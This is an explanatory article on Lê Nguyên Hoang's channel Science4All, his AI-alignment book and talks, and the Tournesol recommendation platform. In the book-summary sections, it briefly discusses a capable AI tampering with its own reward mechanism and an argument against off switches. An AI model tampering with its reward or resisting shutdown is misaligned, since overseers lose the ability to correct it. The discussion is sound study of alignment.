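# Science4All's influence on French-language public discussion of AI safety and ethics

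## What Science4All is and how many people it reaches

Science4All is a French-language YouTube channel about mathematics, science and artificial intelligence (AI). Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who does research on the security of machine learning, writes and presents it. He started with popular mathematics, and from 2017 he also made videos about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. Over the following years he came to argue that the urgent problem was AI systems already in use, above all those that choose what people watch and read.

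Subscriber and view counts are an incomplete measure of Science4All's reach, which is the number of people who saw its content. They don't show its influence, or how French-language public discussion changed because people saw that content.

### Hoang and the channel

Hoang earned an engineering degree at the École Polytechnique in France and a doctorate in applied mathematics at the École Polytechnique de Montréal, then did a postdoc at MIT. According to the organisers of the machine-learning conference AMLD, he became a science communicator in 2016 at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. He also researched AI security there. He has since co-founded Calicarpa, a company that sells training and advice on the security of machine-learning systems, and Tournesol, a non-profit platform that recommends videos based on contributors' comparisons.

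Science4All was first a website, science4all.org, which Hoang launched in April 2012 so that researchers and enthusiasts could explain science to each other. Hoang says many friends promised articles but few delivered, so he wrote most of them himself. The home page still shows a random sample of articles, on topics such as Cantor's infinities, Shannon's information theory, fractals and the regulation of electricity markets. When Hoang wrote his description of the site, it had about 400 visits a day.

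He added two YouTube channels, one in English and one in French, and describes the French one as the more popular. In his biography, he gives a single date, "since 2012", for the articles and both channels. He has also run Wandida, a channel of short courses; ZettaBytes, which carries interviews with researchers; and Robustly Beneficial, a podcast on AI safety. He is one of the voices of the French podcast Axiome. Some people will have met his arguments only through these other projects, so Science4All's figures undercount his audience by an unknown amount.

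### AI alignment and recommendation algorithms

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people want or would endorse, rather than a flawed stand-in for it. Stand-ins are common because a machine-learning system needs a number to increase, and what people want is rarely expressed as a number.

A recommendation algorithm selects and ranks what each user of a platform sees. Platforms often optimise for engagement, which they measure through clicks, viewing time and reactions. In its simplest form, the algorithm predicts how many minutes a user will spend on each candidate video and puts the video with the highest prediction at the top of the screen. It then records what the user did and adjusts its predictions.

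In a hypothetical case, someone who sleeps badly opens the app at midnight. The algorithm could recommend a four-minute video by a sleep doctor, who ends by telling viewers to put the phone away, or a run of alarming videos about what insomnia does to the brain, which this user will probably watch for 35 minutes. It ranks the alarming videos first. The user watches them, sleeps worse and comes back the next night, and both nights count as successes on the platform's measure. Nobody at the company intended harm, and the prediction was correct. A better predictor would not help, because the problem is the quantity that the system maximises. Real systems combine many more signals, but the same problem arises whenever those signals track attention more closely than they track the user's interests.

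Outsiders take roughly the same lesson from the channel. The Dutch technology organisation Waag includes it in a list of learning resources, and Waag's *Science4All* describes the core lesson as being that platforms choose to optimise for engagement instead of truth or well-being, with predictable harms. Waag also rates the videos as more technically ambitious than most French-language material on AI, which may limit the size of their audience.

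### The size of the audience

In early 2020 the AMLD organisers credited Science4All with over 165,000 subscribers. Later, undated biographies of Hoang give over 200,000 (SICT Doctoral School's *Lê Nguyên Hoang*) and over 220,000 (the online magazine Polytechnique Insights). The highest figure, 240,000 subscribers and 19 million views, comes from undated notes to two episodes of the podcast *Le Futurologue*, which the aggregator My Podcast Data reproduces. Another episode in the same list covers the dispute between the *New York Times* and OpenAI, which reached court at the end of 2023, so 2024 is a reasonable guess for their date.

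The channel gained about 75,000 subscribers, or roughly 45%, between the 2020 figure and the highest one. There are too few dated figures to tell whether the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 sped up this growth.

Science4All's 240,000 subscribers are a respectable number for a French science channel, but the largest channels have far more. e-penser, the general science channel that Bruce Benamran started in 2013, has 1.14 million subscribers and 121 million views, which is 4.75 times Science4All's subscribers and 6.4 times its views. ScienceEtonnante has even more subscribers, with 1.41 million in September 2024 according to vidIQ's *ScienceEtonnante YouTube Channel Stats*. Two channels are closer to Science4All in size. String Theory FR had 252,000 subscribers in June 2025, according to vidIQ's *String Theory FR YouTube Channel Stats*, and the astrophysics channel Le Sense of Wonder has 170,000,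 according to vidIQ's *Le Sense Of Wonder*.

| Channel | Subscribers | Total views | Views per subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceEtonnante | 1.41 million | 122.7 million | 87 |
| e-penser | 1.14 million | 121 million | 106 |
| String Theory FR | 252,000 | 17.9 million | 71 |
| Science4All | 240,000 | 19 million | 79 |
| Le Sense of Wonder | 170,000 | 5.8 million | 34 |

Science4All has 79 views per subscriber, which is in the middle of the range for this small group. The ratio depends on how many videos a channel has published and how old they are, so it is weak evidence about viewer loyalty, but it does not suggest an unusual audience.

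Lecture Jeunesse, a French association that studies the reading and cultural habits of young people, put the combined views of the five biggest French-language science channels at 900 million. Science4All's lifetime total is about 2% of that. It is also one of many such channels. *Statistiques sur la vulgarisation scientifique en français sur YouTube* (Sibaud, 2021) reported on a study of more than 600 French-language science channels and 70,000 videos. Still, moving to video, and to French, gave Hoang an audience he would not otherwise have had. At 400 visits a day, his website would have needed about 130 years to collect 19 million visits.

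The 19 million views cover everything on the channel, including views from people who watched a geometry series and left before the first AI video. YouTube displays a count under each video, but the published totals aren't broken down by subject, so 19 million is an upper limit on views of the AI videos, not an estimate. The totals also don't show whether the AI videos did better or worse than the mathematics videos.

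The number of views also doesn't show how many people watched. If half of the 19 million views went to videos about AI and each viewer watched five of those videos, the audience would be 1.9 million people. If a quarter went to AI and each viewer watched twenty, it would be fewer than 240,000. Both sets of assumptions are guesses and neither is absurd, yet the results differ by a factor of eight. Subscriber counts include people who no longer watch, since people seldom unsubscribe when they stop.

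### The debate the channel entered

Hoang was joining an argument that journalists had already divided into two. The best account of this division is *Robots vs algorithmes*, by the French sociologists Crépel and Cardon (2022). They collected 29,342 articles on AI and algorithms published from 2015 to 2019 by 47 general American and British news outlets. The annual number of such articles rose by 163% over those years, while coverage of art, culture, the economy and technology in general stayed fairly stable.

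To find critical articles, Crépel and Cardon labelled 2,000 headlines by hand as critical or not, trained a classifier on the labels and checked its results manually. "Robots put jobs at risk" counted as critical, but "AI to create more than 7m jobs" did not. The classifier identified 2,091 critical articles, around 7% of the total. The researchers then extracted the most frequent terms from the full texts, linked terms that occurred in the same sentence, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the resulting network into 23 themes.

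The two largest themes are at opposite ends of the map. "Web Algorithms", with 22% of the critical articles, covers Facebook's news feed, Google's search results and YouTube's recommendations. "Future of AI", with 18%, covers machines that match or surpass humans, including the possibility of human extinction. The next largest themes were job automation, killer robots and facial recognition.

Crépel and Cardon divided the map in half and found two ways of writing about harm. On the robots side, the victims are humans in general, the verbs include *destroy*, *enslave* and *replace*, and the danger is decades or centuries away. They call this prophecy. On the algorithms side, the victims are particular people, such as children, women, black patients or Facebook users. The complaints are about bias, surveillance, censorship and the spread of false information, and they involve products already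 on the market. They call this critique.

Phrases such as "superintelligence control problem" appeared in the robots theme, and "recommendation algorithm" in the algorithms theme. Hoang's mature position combines the two, since he applies the idea of alignment, which developed around imagined future machines, to the software behind YouTube's home page. That combination was unusual compared with this map, but its parts were not new. Articles in the two largest themes appeared steadily throughout the five years, so English-language readers could regularly read about worries over superintelligence and recommendations before and during Hoang's first AI videos.

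It is unclear how far this applies to France, because the corpus contains no French newspapers. Crépel and Cardon explicitly make no claim that it is representative even of the British and American press. The classifier also relied on headlines, so it would miss a critical article with a neutral headline.

### What is known about French science YouTubers

A narrower study of the French press does include Science4All. In *La médiatisation des vulgarisateurs scientifiques sur YouTube*, Blanchard (2025) examined 176 articles from March 2016 to April 2022 that mention any of fourteen French-language science channels or their makers. He sorted the articles by the YouTuber's role. In 54 articles (31%), the YouTuber appeared as an expert, meaning someone who steers the debate or settles a question. In 63, the name served as a link to another subject or event. Only 17 were about the YouTuber.

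Blanchard distinguishes two images that journalists build: the expert who enlightens, with degrees and a university connection, and the young, passionate amateur who inspires. Hoang's doctorate and post at EPFL seem to put him with the experts, but that is an inference from his career. Blanchard numbers the channels in his results instead of naming them, so readers can't tell which score is Science4All's.

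In the numbered results, the most-covered channel appears in 38 articles, one channel appears in none, and the median is between nine and ten. Whichever row belongs to Science4All, the channel or Hoang featured in at most 38 of these articles over six years, on any subject, including mathematics. A single channel accounted for 25 of the 54 expert appearances. If Hoang's ideas spread widely in those years, it was probably not mainly through these articles.

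The fullest evidence on audiences is a survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for Lecture Jeunesse in autumn 2019. *Les 15-25 ans et les YouTubers scientifiques* (de Leusse-Le Guillou, Perronnet and colleagues, 2020) reports the answers of 1,000 people aged 15 to 25 in France. About 43% watched science videos on YouTube at least once a week. Computing and mathematics, the subjects closest to Hoang's, drew 24% and 20% of respondents, compared with 39% each for health and consumer technology. The survey did not list AI as a topic.

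Ipsos showed respondents a list of twelve science YouTubers that included e-penser but not Science4All, so the survey did not measure how many young people had heard of Hoang. It also excluded everyone over 25, who may well make up much of his audience.

It is more useful on how viewers find such channels. When asked how they had discovered the science channels they watched, 46% of viewers named a recommendation on YouTube's home page, 45% their own searches, and only 13% an article in the press or online. Science4All therefore probably gets a good part of its audience from YouTube's recommendation algorithm, even though it criticises such algorithms. Its influence is also hard to isolate because 45% of these viewers watched science videos in English as well, and could have picked up the same ideas about AI from British or American channels.

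Viewers gave science YouTubers some authority. More of them rated science YouTubers above a radio programme for reliability than below it (26% against 15%), though far more rated them below a university lecture than above it. 61% said they had changed their mind about a subject, often or from time to time, after watching a science video about it. This is the survey's closest measure of influence, but it relies on viewers' own memory and covers science videos in general.

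## 2017 to 2020: explaining AI alignment in French

In early 2020 the AMLD organisers listed two books by Hoang, one on Bayesianism and one on AI ethics. The two subjects are related. Bayesianism is the view that a rational thinker assigns probabilities to beliefs and revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Hoang wrote the Robustly Beneficial Wiki, a reference site, mainly with two colleagues at EPFL. In it they relay the argument that the same rule would be the ideal form of machine learning for a computer with unlimited power. Real computers fall far short of that, and much of the theory of AI is about what they can do instead. So a mathematics channel could take up AI without changing its methods much.

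BetaSeries, a site for keeping track of television series, also catalogues Science4All's videos. It lists *De l'IA à la superintelligence* ("From AI to superintelligence") as episode 25 of a series called *Intelligence Artificielle*. Episode 26, on five catastrophes that an AI could cause, was number 159 on the channel. If the numbering is complete, about one in six of the channel's videos up to then belonged to the AI series. The newest paper in episode 25's reading list dates from December 2017, so Hoang probably released the episode that winter and began the series earlier in 2017.

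### The argument about takeoff

Episode 25 is about "AI takeoff", the transition from AI below human level to superintelligence. In his summary, Hoang wrote that many people expect takeoff to be relatively fast and hard to predict, which would make it a kind of time bomb.

The reasoning comes from the works he recommended with the video, above all *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Designing AI systems is an intellectual task, so once a machine does it as well as its makers, it can design a better machine, which is then better at designing the next one. Bostrom defines the speed of improvement as the skilled effort going into the system divided by how hard the system is to improve. During a takeoff, the machine supplies more and more of that effort itself, so the total effort grows.

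Suppose, as an invented example, that a machine at this point needs 24 months to double its ability, and that each doubling halves the time needed for the next. The first five doublings take 46.5 months and multiply its ability by 32. The next five multiply it by 32 again in about six weeks. People used to the pace of the first years would have very little time to react. They would also have had trouble predicting the start, because nobody knows in advance how good a machine must be at AI research for the loop to begin.

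Hoang's list also included the paper on AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported that it went from random play to superhuman chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. This is good evidence that AI progress does not naturally stop at the human level. It is much weaker evidence for takeoff, since AlphaZero practised games with fixed rules and never redesigned its own learning algorithm, which human engineers had written.

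The main objection is that improvements get harder to find. If each doubling in the example also makes the next one twice as hard, the extra ability and the extra difficulty cancel out. Every doubling then takes 24 months, and ten of them take 20 years instead of four. Chips and electricity may also limit progress. Hoang seems to have had energy in mind, because he linked to a video on peak oil and to a talk by the physicist Julie Grollier on how much energy computers use.

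*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which was on Hoang's list, asked machine-learning researchers how likely it was that AI would become vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of matching them. The median answer was 10%. The typical researcher in this survey therefore also thought a fast takeoff unlikely, although "many people" did expect one.

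The usual reply to the objection about physical limits is that they matter only if they are close to human-level intelligence. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, so it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the physical maximum. Sceptics also point out that earlier predictions of human-level AI failed. Those failures show that forecasters are unreliable, which is a reason to distrust any confident forecast, including one that human-level AI won't arrive soon. These replies don't show that takeoff would be fast, only that the two objections don't rule it out.

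By 2019 Hoang's case depended less on this argument. Describing their upcoming book on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, El Mhamdi and Hoang put the probability of human-level AI by 2025 at no less than 1%, which they called very conservative. They based the figure on surveys of experts, the record of past expert predictions and some theoretical considerations, and thought it was enough to justify extreme worry. They added that a reader who rejected this could still accept that making AI beneficial was urgent, because of the systems already in use. Their main thesis therefore did not depend on the dispute about takeoff. *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2018) proposed a research programme for alignment. The introduction to its February 2020 revision also bases the case for urgency on recommendation algorithms, and it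 puts existential risks last in a list of concerns.

### *Le fabuleux chantier*

El Mahdi El Mhamdi, the book's co-author, had just finished a doctorate at EPFL on the robustness of biological networks and of machine learning spread over many computers. Hoang and El Mhamdi (2019) wrote the 296-page *Le fabuleux chantier* (roughly, "The fabulous endeavour") for readers with no background in AI. They defended three theses: making AI beneficial is urgent, it is a huge challenge, and people with all sorts of talents should therefore get the best conditions to help.

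The full title ends with "robustement bénéfique" (robustly beneficial). An AI system is beneficial if its effects are good for people. It is robustly beneficial if those effects stay good when the data are biased, when someone attacks the system, when the world changes, or when its designers are unsure what is morally right. Hoang gives the example of a system that is right 99.9999% of the time. A recommendation algorithm with that accuracy that makes billions of decisions a day would still make thousands of errors daily. An attacker can make things worse by looking for inputs on which the system fails.

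The technical chapters correspond closely to the roadmap paper, in which Hoang splits alignment into five jobs and gives each to an imaginary character, from Erin, who collects the data, to Alice, who acts. This division could apply, for example, to a system deciding whether to recommend a video claiming that a vaccine causes infertility.

Erin's job is to gather reliable data, such as medical findings and records of who watched the video, without violating people's privacy. Dave uses the data to estimate how likely the claim is to be true and what would follow if a million people saw it. He has to allow for the possibility that someone has planted false data, and he should consider several explanations instead of settling on one.

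Charlie then scores how desirable each outcome is, which means finding out what people want. One method is to have them choose between pairs of options. In a common model, each option *i* has a hidden score θᵢ for a given person, who picks *i* over *j* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Fitting the model to people's choices gives estimates of their scores. People will disagree about the vaccine video, so Charlie also needs a voting rule, such as taking the median score. But a 5 from one person may not mean the same as a 5 from another, a problem Hoang leaves open.

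Bob turns the scores into rewards, and Alice chooses the actions she expects to bring the most reward over time. El Mhamdi and Hoang consider Bob's job perhaps the most critical and most neglected of all. A capable system might tamper with the mechanism that delivers its rewards, much as a person can short-circuit pleasure with drugs. They propose designing rewards so that the system has an incentive to protect the mechanism, and they present this as a research problem and not as a solution.

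The division is useful because a statistician can work on the problem of poisoned data without settling any moral question. Hoang hopes that researchers can tackle the subproblems independently, but the parts must also work together. If Charlie's scores are slightly wrong, a very capable Alice will efficiently pursue a slightly wrong goal. Hoang calls much of the proposal speculative.

Two of the book's positions are more contentious. El Mhamdi and Hoang reject declared preferences as a goal for AI, because people are biased and inconsistent, and they favor volitions, meaning what people would want to want. This distinction makes sense for the sleepless viewer who keeps watching but wishes to stop. However, someone has to decide what other people would want on reflection, and El Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that little research existed on how to do so.

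They also argue that an off switch may itself be a flaw, because a hacker or a tired, drunk or blackmailed engineer could press it. That is a fair security concern for a service that billions of people use. But if the designers have chosen the wrong objective, a switch may be the only quick remedy, so the argument is a better reason to guard the switch well than to leave it out.

### How readers received the book

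The most detailed criticism came before publication, from forum users who read the outline. El Mhamdi and Hoang planned to call the book "AI kills", arguing that recommendation algorithms had caused deaths as a side effect of spreading anti-vaccination claims and stigmatising minorities in Myanmar. They admitted that the title was clickbait. One commenter replied that a calmer title would attract fewer but better informed readers and would be less likely to politicise the subject. This persuaded El Mhamdi and Hoang to drop the title.

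Another reader worried that telling the public an AI race was inevitable might help to fuel one. A third, who liked Hoang's videos, thought both they and the outline personified AI too much, and wanted more on the good that AI had done. Hoang agreed that the book should discuss personification, but defended personifying AI as a useful way to anticipate what a reward-seeking system will do. The complaint is partly fair for a series about takeoff, where it is easy to slip from "the system maximises a number" to "the system wants power".

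These were English-language comments on a summary, mostly from people who already cared about AI risk. After publication, EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI* (2019) covered the book favorably, which is to be expected because EPFL is the authors' own institution. It quotes El Mhamdi as saying that nobody needs "far-fetched, sophisticated AI" to see the urgency.

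A broadcast about the book followed on 27 April 2020. The short programme notes in Avis d'experts' *How to make artificial intelligence work for you* (2020) mention that AI is already present in everyday life, but name the superintelligence that AI "will doubtless soon become" as the major issue. These notes are weak evidence about the broadcast itself, but their writer took the book to be chiefly about superintelligence, five months after its authors had tried to steer readers towards present systems.

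Hoang expected his YouTube audience to be the book's main readership. If he was right, the book did more to deepen existing viewers' knowledge than to reach new people. The following year, he and Rachid Guerraoui published another popular book on AI, the 217-page *Turing à la plage* ("Turing at the beach") (Guerraoui and Hoang, 2020). Guerraoui led the EPFL laboratory where El Mhamdi had done his doctorate.

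### Work with other French YouTubers

Hoang's longest collaboration was with Thibaut Giraud, a philosopher who runs the channel Monsieur Phi. Together they presented Axiome, a podcast on the border between mathematics and philosophy. Rephonic's *Axiome*, a page of podcast statistics, lists 31 episodes and implies that the show began around 2017. Giraud contributed a trained philosopher's questions and an audience interested in philosophy. AI seems to have been only one of the show's subjects, since in recent episodes the two men discuss the Covid lockdown, their own use of social media, intellectual property and crime statistics. The show's 58 ratings average 4.9 out of 5, which suggests a devoted audience but is little evidence of its size.

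In the latest episode listed, Giraud interviews Hoang and Tristan, of the channel Risque Alpha, about "SmartPoop", a science-fiction story the two had written together and released both free online and as a printed edition for sale. The previous episode covers a *New York Times* video from November 2021, so the interview came after Hoang made the takeoff series. The story gave him a way to reach people who might read fiction but would never sit through an explanation of reward functions.

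Giraud had also given a lecture of his own on superintelligence, which Hoang linked to under the takeoff episode. This matters for judging Hoang's influence because a French viewer who learned about superintelligence from YouTube in those years could have learned about it from Hoang, Giraud or both.

Hoang linked in the same place to a ScienceEtonnante video on Go and AI, and to Le Réveilleur's peak-oil video. Neither link is evidence of collaboration, as anyone can put a link in a description without asking. The links also sent Hoang's viewers to other channels. A recommendation of Hoang's channel by ScienceEtonnante, which later had almost six times his subscribers, would have mattered far more.

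Nearly everything else on the list about takeoff was in English: Bostrom's book, essays from the blog Wait But Why, a page from the rationalist forum LessWrong, and Robert Miles's YouTube channel on AI safety. Hoang was bringing an existing debate to people who might not have followed it in English. The videos could matter a great deal to them, even though the central argument was not his.

### Talks and the English-language podcast

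Hoang told the forum's readers in 2019 that he had given many public talks and found it easy to interest all sorts of audiences, including start-ups. He was more afraid of what the media might do with the subject. He and El Mhamdi launched the French book at EPFL on 28 November 2019, and the school posted a video of the event.

His talk at AMLD's 2020 conference had a more specialised audience, largely people who work with machine learning. The title and abstract of *The fabulous endeavor* (Hoang, 2020) are in English. He used YouTube's recommendation algorithm to argue that the problem was urgent, then sketched the roadmap. Talks like this may have influenced engineers, but they were not part of the French-language public discussion.

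The same goes for the Robustly Beneficial podcast, in which Hoang, El Mhamdi and their colleague Louis Faucon usually discussed one research paper per episode, in English. iVoox's *Robustly Beneficial Podcast* describes episodes 4 to 23, which cover autonomous weapons, learning preferences from comparisons, contact tracing during the pandemic, online arguments about vaccines and the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. One of these episodes discusses a proposal, from research on very capable future AI, to make AI systems safer by having them debate each other, but none is devoted to takeoff.

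## From 2019: recommendation algorithms and the Tournesol platform

In 2019 the French magazine Usbek & Rica interviewed Hoang about ethical design and the transparency of algorithms. He argued that some digital companies, Instagram above all, pursue attention instead of profit, and he called attention the new oil. He said the same of YouTubers, including himself. He didn't monetise his channel, but as it grew he could get contracts, and writing a book became much easier. He overstated the point about profit, since Instagram makes its money by selling attention to advertisers. Still, readers could follow the argument without having an opinion about superintelligence.

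In February 2020 he made a fuller case, in English, on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruists try to work out which problems are the best use of time and money, and some had settled on the risks of distant AI. In *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause*, Hoang (2020) argued that the top priority should be short-term alignment, by which he meant aligning AI systems already in wide use, above all recommendation algorithms. He thought this was true whether or not effective altruists worried about distant AI.

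### The argument for short-term alignment

Hoang started from the importance of information. He argued that language, writing, printing and computers each transformed societies, and that most people, from chief executives to babysitters, now spend their working days collecting, storing, analysing and passing on information. Whoever controls its flow therefore has a lot of power.

He then argued that a handful of algorithms control more of that flow than all humans combined, and that YouTube's controls the most. According to YouTube's own figures, about 2 billion people used the site and watched a billion hours of video a day, 70% of it through recommendations. That is half an hour per user per day, including 21 minutes of recommended videos. These figures don't show what people would have watched without recommendations, since someone who clicks on a recommended video might have searched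 for it anyway.

The next premise was that other good causes depend on good information. Hoang's most concrete example was measles, which killed 140,000 people in 2018 although a vaccine exists. He wrote that if better information had prevented even 10% of those deaths, aligned recommendations could save tens of thousands of lives. The 10% was an assumption, and it amounts to 14,000 deaths a year, so saving tens of thousands of lives would take at least two years. In 2021 Hoang, Louis Faucon and El Mhamdi published "Recommendation algorithms, a neglected opportunity for public health" in the *Revue Médecine et Philosophie*.

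He made similar arguments about animal suffering and critical thinking. Many people know little about industrial farming, he said, and an algorithm could introduce them to communities that enjoy trying meat substitutes. Social media tend to reward sarcasm and caricature with likes, but they could instead reward people for changing their minds.

To readers who cared mainly about distant AI, Hoang made a more strategic argument. He said that aligning very capable systems would probably take thousands of researchers, engineers, managers and politicians, who would be much easier to recruit with a problem they could already see. Work on present systems would also be good practice, because it raises the same questions about whose preferences count and how to persuade a large company to act on them. Hoang admitted that this was why he cared so much about short-term alignment. So he still worried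 about superintelligence, but thought that starting with present systems was a better way to work on it.

Finally, he argued that universities, industry and effective altruists were neglecting the problem. Elsewhere on the forum, posting as len.hoang.lnh, he said he had discussed it with doctors, teachers, journalists, YouTubers and others, and that after about half an hour essentially all of them agreed they had overlooked it. This is weak evidence, because people often agree with an enthusiast who has just explained something to them at length.

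### Objections from effective altruists

One commenter accepted that the problem was plausibly worth some work, but did not think Hoang had shown that it deserved more than the alternatives. Another downvoted the post for the same reason. Hoang had not compared causes by their scale, how neglected they are and how much progress extra effort would bring, as effective altruists usually do. The first commenter added that charities already had proven ways to reduce disease and poverty without help from YouTube, and that campaigns aimed at companies might do more for animals than better recommendations would.

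Hoang replied that the impact of recommendations is very hard to quantify, and cited an experiment that he dated to 2013. Facebook removed 10% of the negative posts from some users' news feeds and 10% of the positive posts from others'. Within a week, the first group was posting more positive content and the second more negative. He argued that a fully aligned system, running for months, could do much more. The experiment is good evidence that feeds affect behaviour, but the objection was about the size of the effect, which Hoang did not give.

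He also argued that because recommendations affect every other cause, the problem of recommendations must be at least as large as any of them, but this doesn't follow. If there were ten equally serious problems and better recommendations solved 1% of each, the total benefit would equal solving a tenth of one problem.

He was more cautious about tractability. Google, Facebook and Twitter had recently taken steps towards more ethical algorithms, which suggested that pressure worked. He expected many small changes to help, but thought a near-perfect recommendation algorithm was far out of reach. In another discussion he wrote that aligning recommendation algorithms might be harder than aligning human-level AI, because people would have to get the objective right without a human-level AI's help, while video makers adapted to every change to keep their view counts up. If he was right, effective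 altruists had reason to doubt that their money would achieve much, although small improvements might still be worth having.

Another commenter asked whose values an aligned algorithm would serve. Hoang wanted it to recommend videos on animal suffering and the long-term future, but the average meat-eater probably doesn't want to see videos about slaughterhouses. Libertarians, socialists and feminists could each say that a properly aligned algorithm would promote their own ideas. The post itself seems to offer no easy answer, and the platform Hoang was about to build is best understood as an attempt to find one by letting a large number of people decide.

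### How Tournesol works

Hoang and a few friends spent about a year building Tournesol (French for "sunflower") in their spare time. It opened to contributors around the start of 2021, and in April they founded a non-profit association to support it. In the paper *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) said they aimed to build a large, secure and trustworthy database of human judgments about what algorithms should recommend. They argued that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data, because anyone who can plant data can steer the result.

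A Tournesol contributor picks two videos and moves a slider towards the one they think more people should see. They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, including reliability, clarity, importance and whether a video encourages better habits. Tournesol uses comparisons because people use star ratings differently. If very rigorous viewers rate mathematics videos and easy-going viewers rate cooking videos, the mathematics videos could look less reliable.

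The software then calculates a score for each video that a contributor has compared, and since September 2023 it has used a system called Solidago to do this. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the larger the gap between two scores, the further the contributor will move the slider. If the gap is *t*, the expected position is coth *t* − 1/*t*, where 0 is the middle of the slider and 1 is the end. A gap of 1 gives 0.31 and a gap of 3 gives 0.67. The software looks for scores that fit all of a contributor's comparisons reasonably well. Solidago treats a slider left in the middle as evidence that the two videos are about equally good, whereas the 2021 version got no information from it.

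Next, the software calculates how much each account's opinion counts. Contributors with an email address from a trusted domain, such as EPFL's or the World Health Organization's, start with full trust. They can vouch for others, but vouching for one newcomer gives that person a trust score of only about 0.13. Fake accounts that vouch for each other gain nothing unless a trusted contributor has vouched for at least one of them, directly or through others.

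Accounts without any trust still get a small vote. On each video, Solidago limits their combined vote to 2 votes plus 10% of the trusted contributors' total. Suppose 50 fully trusted contributors and 700 unknown accounts have publicly judged a video. The unknown accounts share 7 votes, or 0.01 each, so even if one person controls all 700, the trusted contributors outvote them by 50 to 7.

After putting everyone's scores on a common scale, the software combines them. In the simplest case, with equal votes and no uncertainty, the combined score *z* is the number that minimises

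*z*²/(2*L*) + Σ|*x*ᵢ − *z*|

where the *x*ᵢ are the individual scores and *L* is 0.1 on Tournesol. The first term pulls *z* towards zero, and the second pulls it towards the voters' scores. Each voter pulls equally hard, however extreme their score is.

If 20 voters all give a video 3, the slope of this expression below 3 is 10*z* − 20, so the minimum is at *z* = 2. Another voter who agrees raises the combined score to 2.1. A hostile voter instead lowers it to 1.9, whether they give the video −1 or −1,000. If 30 or more voters all give it 3, the combined score is 3. Tournesol displays scores on a scale from −100 to 100, where a combined score of 2 appears as 89.

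Live scores are more complicated because Tournesol weights votes unequally, allows for uncertainty, and aims for a 20% quantile instead of the median. The lower quantile favors videos that nearly everyone considers good over videos that half the contributors love and half hate. Hoang and colleagues prove that removing one full vote still can't change the combined score by more than 0.1 at this step.

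This security also prevents good videos with few voters from getting high scores. In the simple case, five voters who all give a video 3 produce a combined score of only 0.5, which Tournesol displays as 45. An excellent video that few contributors have watched will therefore rank below a fairly good one that many have watched. A larger *L* would reduce this problem but give each account more power. In simulations with mostly trustworthy users, larger values of *L* made the scores more accurate.

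Tournesol offers its recommendations on its website and, through a browser extension, on YouTube's home page, but it doesn't change YouTube's own algorithm. In *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, VentureBeat's launch coverage from around March 2022, Hoang said that convincing large companies to use the scores would be a huge challenge. Until one does, Tournesol can improve recommendations only for people who seek it out.

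### Could YouTube's algorithm itself become dangerous?

*Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* (2021), an essay on the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss the risks of advanced AI, considered whether Tournesol mattered for those risks too. It reports that Hoang, who had discussed the question with its author, thought YouTube's algorithm had a high probability of reaching human-level general intelligence within about ten years. The author was less confident but took the idea seriously, noting that YouTube profits from better predictions, receives 500 hours of new video every minute, and belongs to Google, which can afford enormous models.

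The danger would come from self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose the algorithm shows millions of people a video forecasting that a share price will collapse. They sell, the price collapses, and the forecast looks accurate. Similarly, an algorithm that recommends divisive political videos may create more demand for them.

One of several objections from readers was that a model trained to predict past data has no incentive to influence the future, because it can't affect what has already happened. The author replied that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, would create that incentive, and that researchers had already tried such a method on YouTube. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the main algorithm used it.

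Another reader doubted that a much larger model would pay for itself. A model a hundred times larger might need about thirty times the revenue, and better-targeted advertisements seemed unlikely to bring that in. The reader also expected the first general AI to come from a company that was actually trying to build it. This second prediction has held up well so far, since the most capable general systems have come from companies that set out to build them.

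The essay also argues that Tournesol could help researchers who want AI systems to learn human values, even if YouTube's algorithm never becomes so capable. These researchers need data on what people prefer on reflection, including the mistakes and attacks that occur in practice. Tournesol could provide such data on an unusual scale if enough people contributed.

### Who contributes

In a 2021 paper, Hoang and colleagues found that a handful of contributors had supplied most of Tournesol's ratings, while the majority had supplied very few. They illustrated different rating styles with two accounts, "le_science4all", which used the ends of the slider, and "aidjango", which stayed near the middle. Judging by the names, both accounts belonged to co-authors. Hoang told VentureBeat, in its coverage of the launch, that the main limitation by far was a lack of data.

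By September 2024 Tournesol had over 10,000 active users, who had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. That is about 19 comparisons per user on average, though the typical user has probably made far fewer if a small group still makes most of them. Each video appears in about 11 comparisons on average. This is a lot of data for a volunteer research project, but it covers a tiny share of YouTube. If the videos average ten minutes, YouTube receives as much new material in about twelve minutes.

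The browser extension has a smaller audience. The Firefox version had 1,707 users in May 2026, down from 1,916 in about October 2025, according to its store page. The Chrome version had about 3,000 users in June 2026, according to ExtScope's statistics page *Tournesol Extension*. ExtScope also recorded a fall of 1,000 over the previous month, but its figures are rounded, so the real fall may have been much smaller.

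It isn't clear how many contributors came from Science4All. Hoang could promote Tournesol to his viewers, an advantage few researchers have when recruiting volunteers. But even if all 10,000 active users had come from the channel, they would be only about 4% of its 240,000 subscribers.

The French-language share of the catalogue is also uncertain. Tournesol recommends videos in English, French and German, and the extension is available in English and French. Most of the 2021 authors worked in France or French-speaking Switzerland, so many of the videos are probably in French. Anyone could check by downloading the public comparisons and looking up each video's language.

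Tournesol advertises the extension with the slogan "Algorithms serving the general interest" and asks for a very large panel of citizens. Its contributors choose to sign up, so they are not representative. Hoang and his co-authors expected young, technology-savvy men to be overrepresented, and they acknowledged that relying on trusted email domains excluded most potential contributors. Tournesol later gave unknown accounts a small vote, which reduced this exclusion but did not end it.

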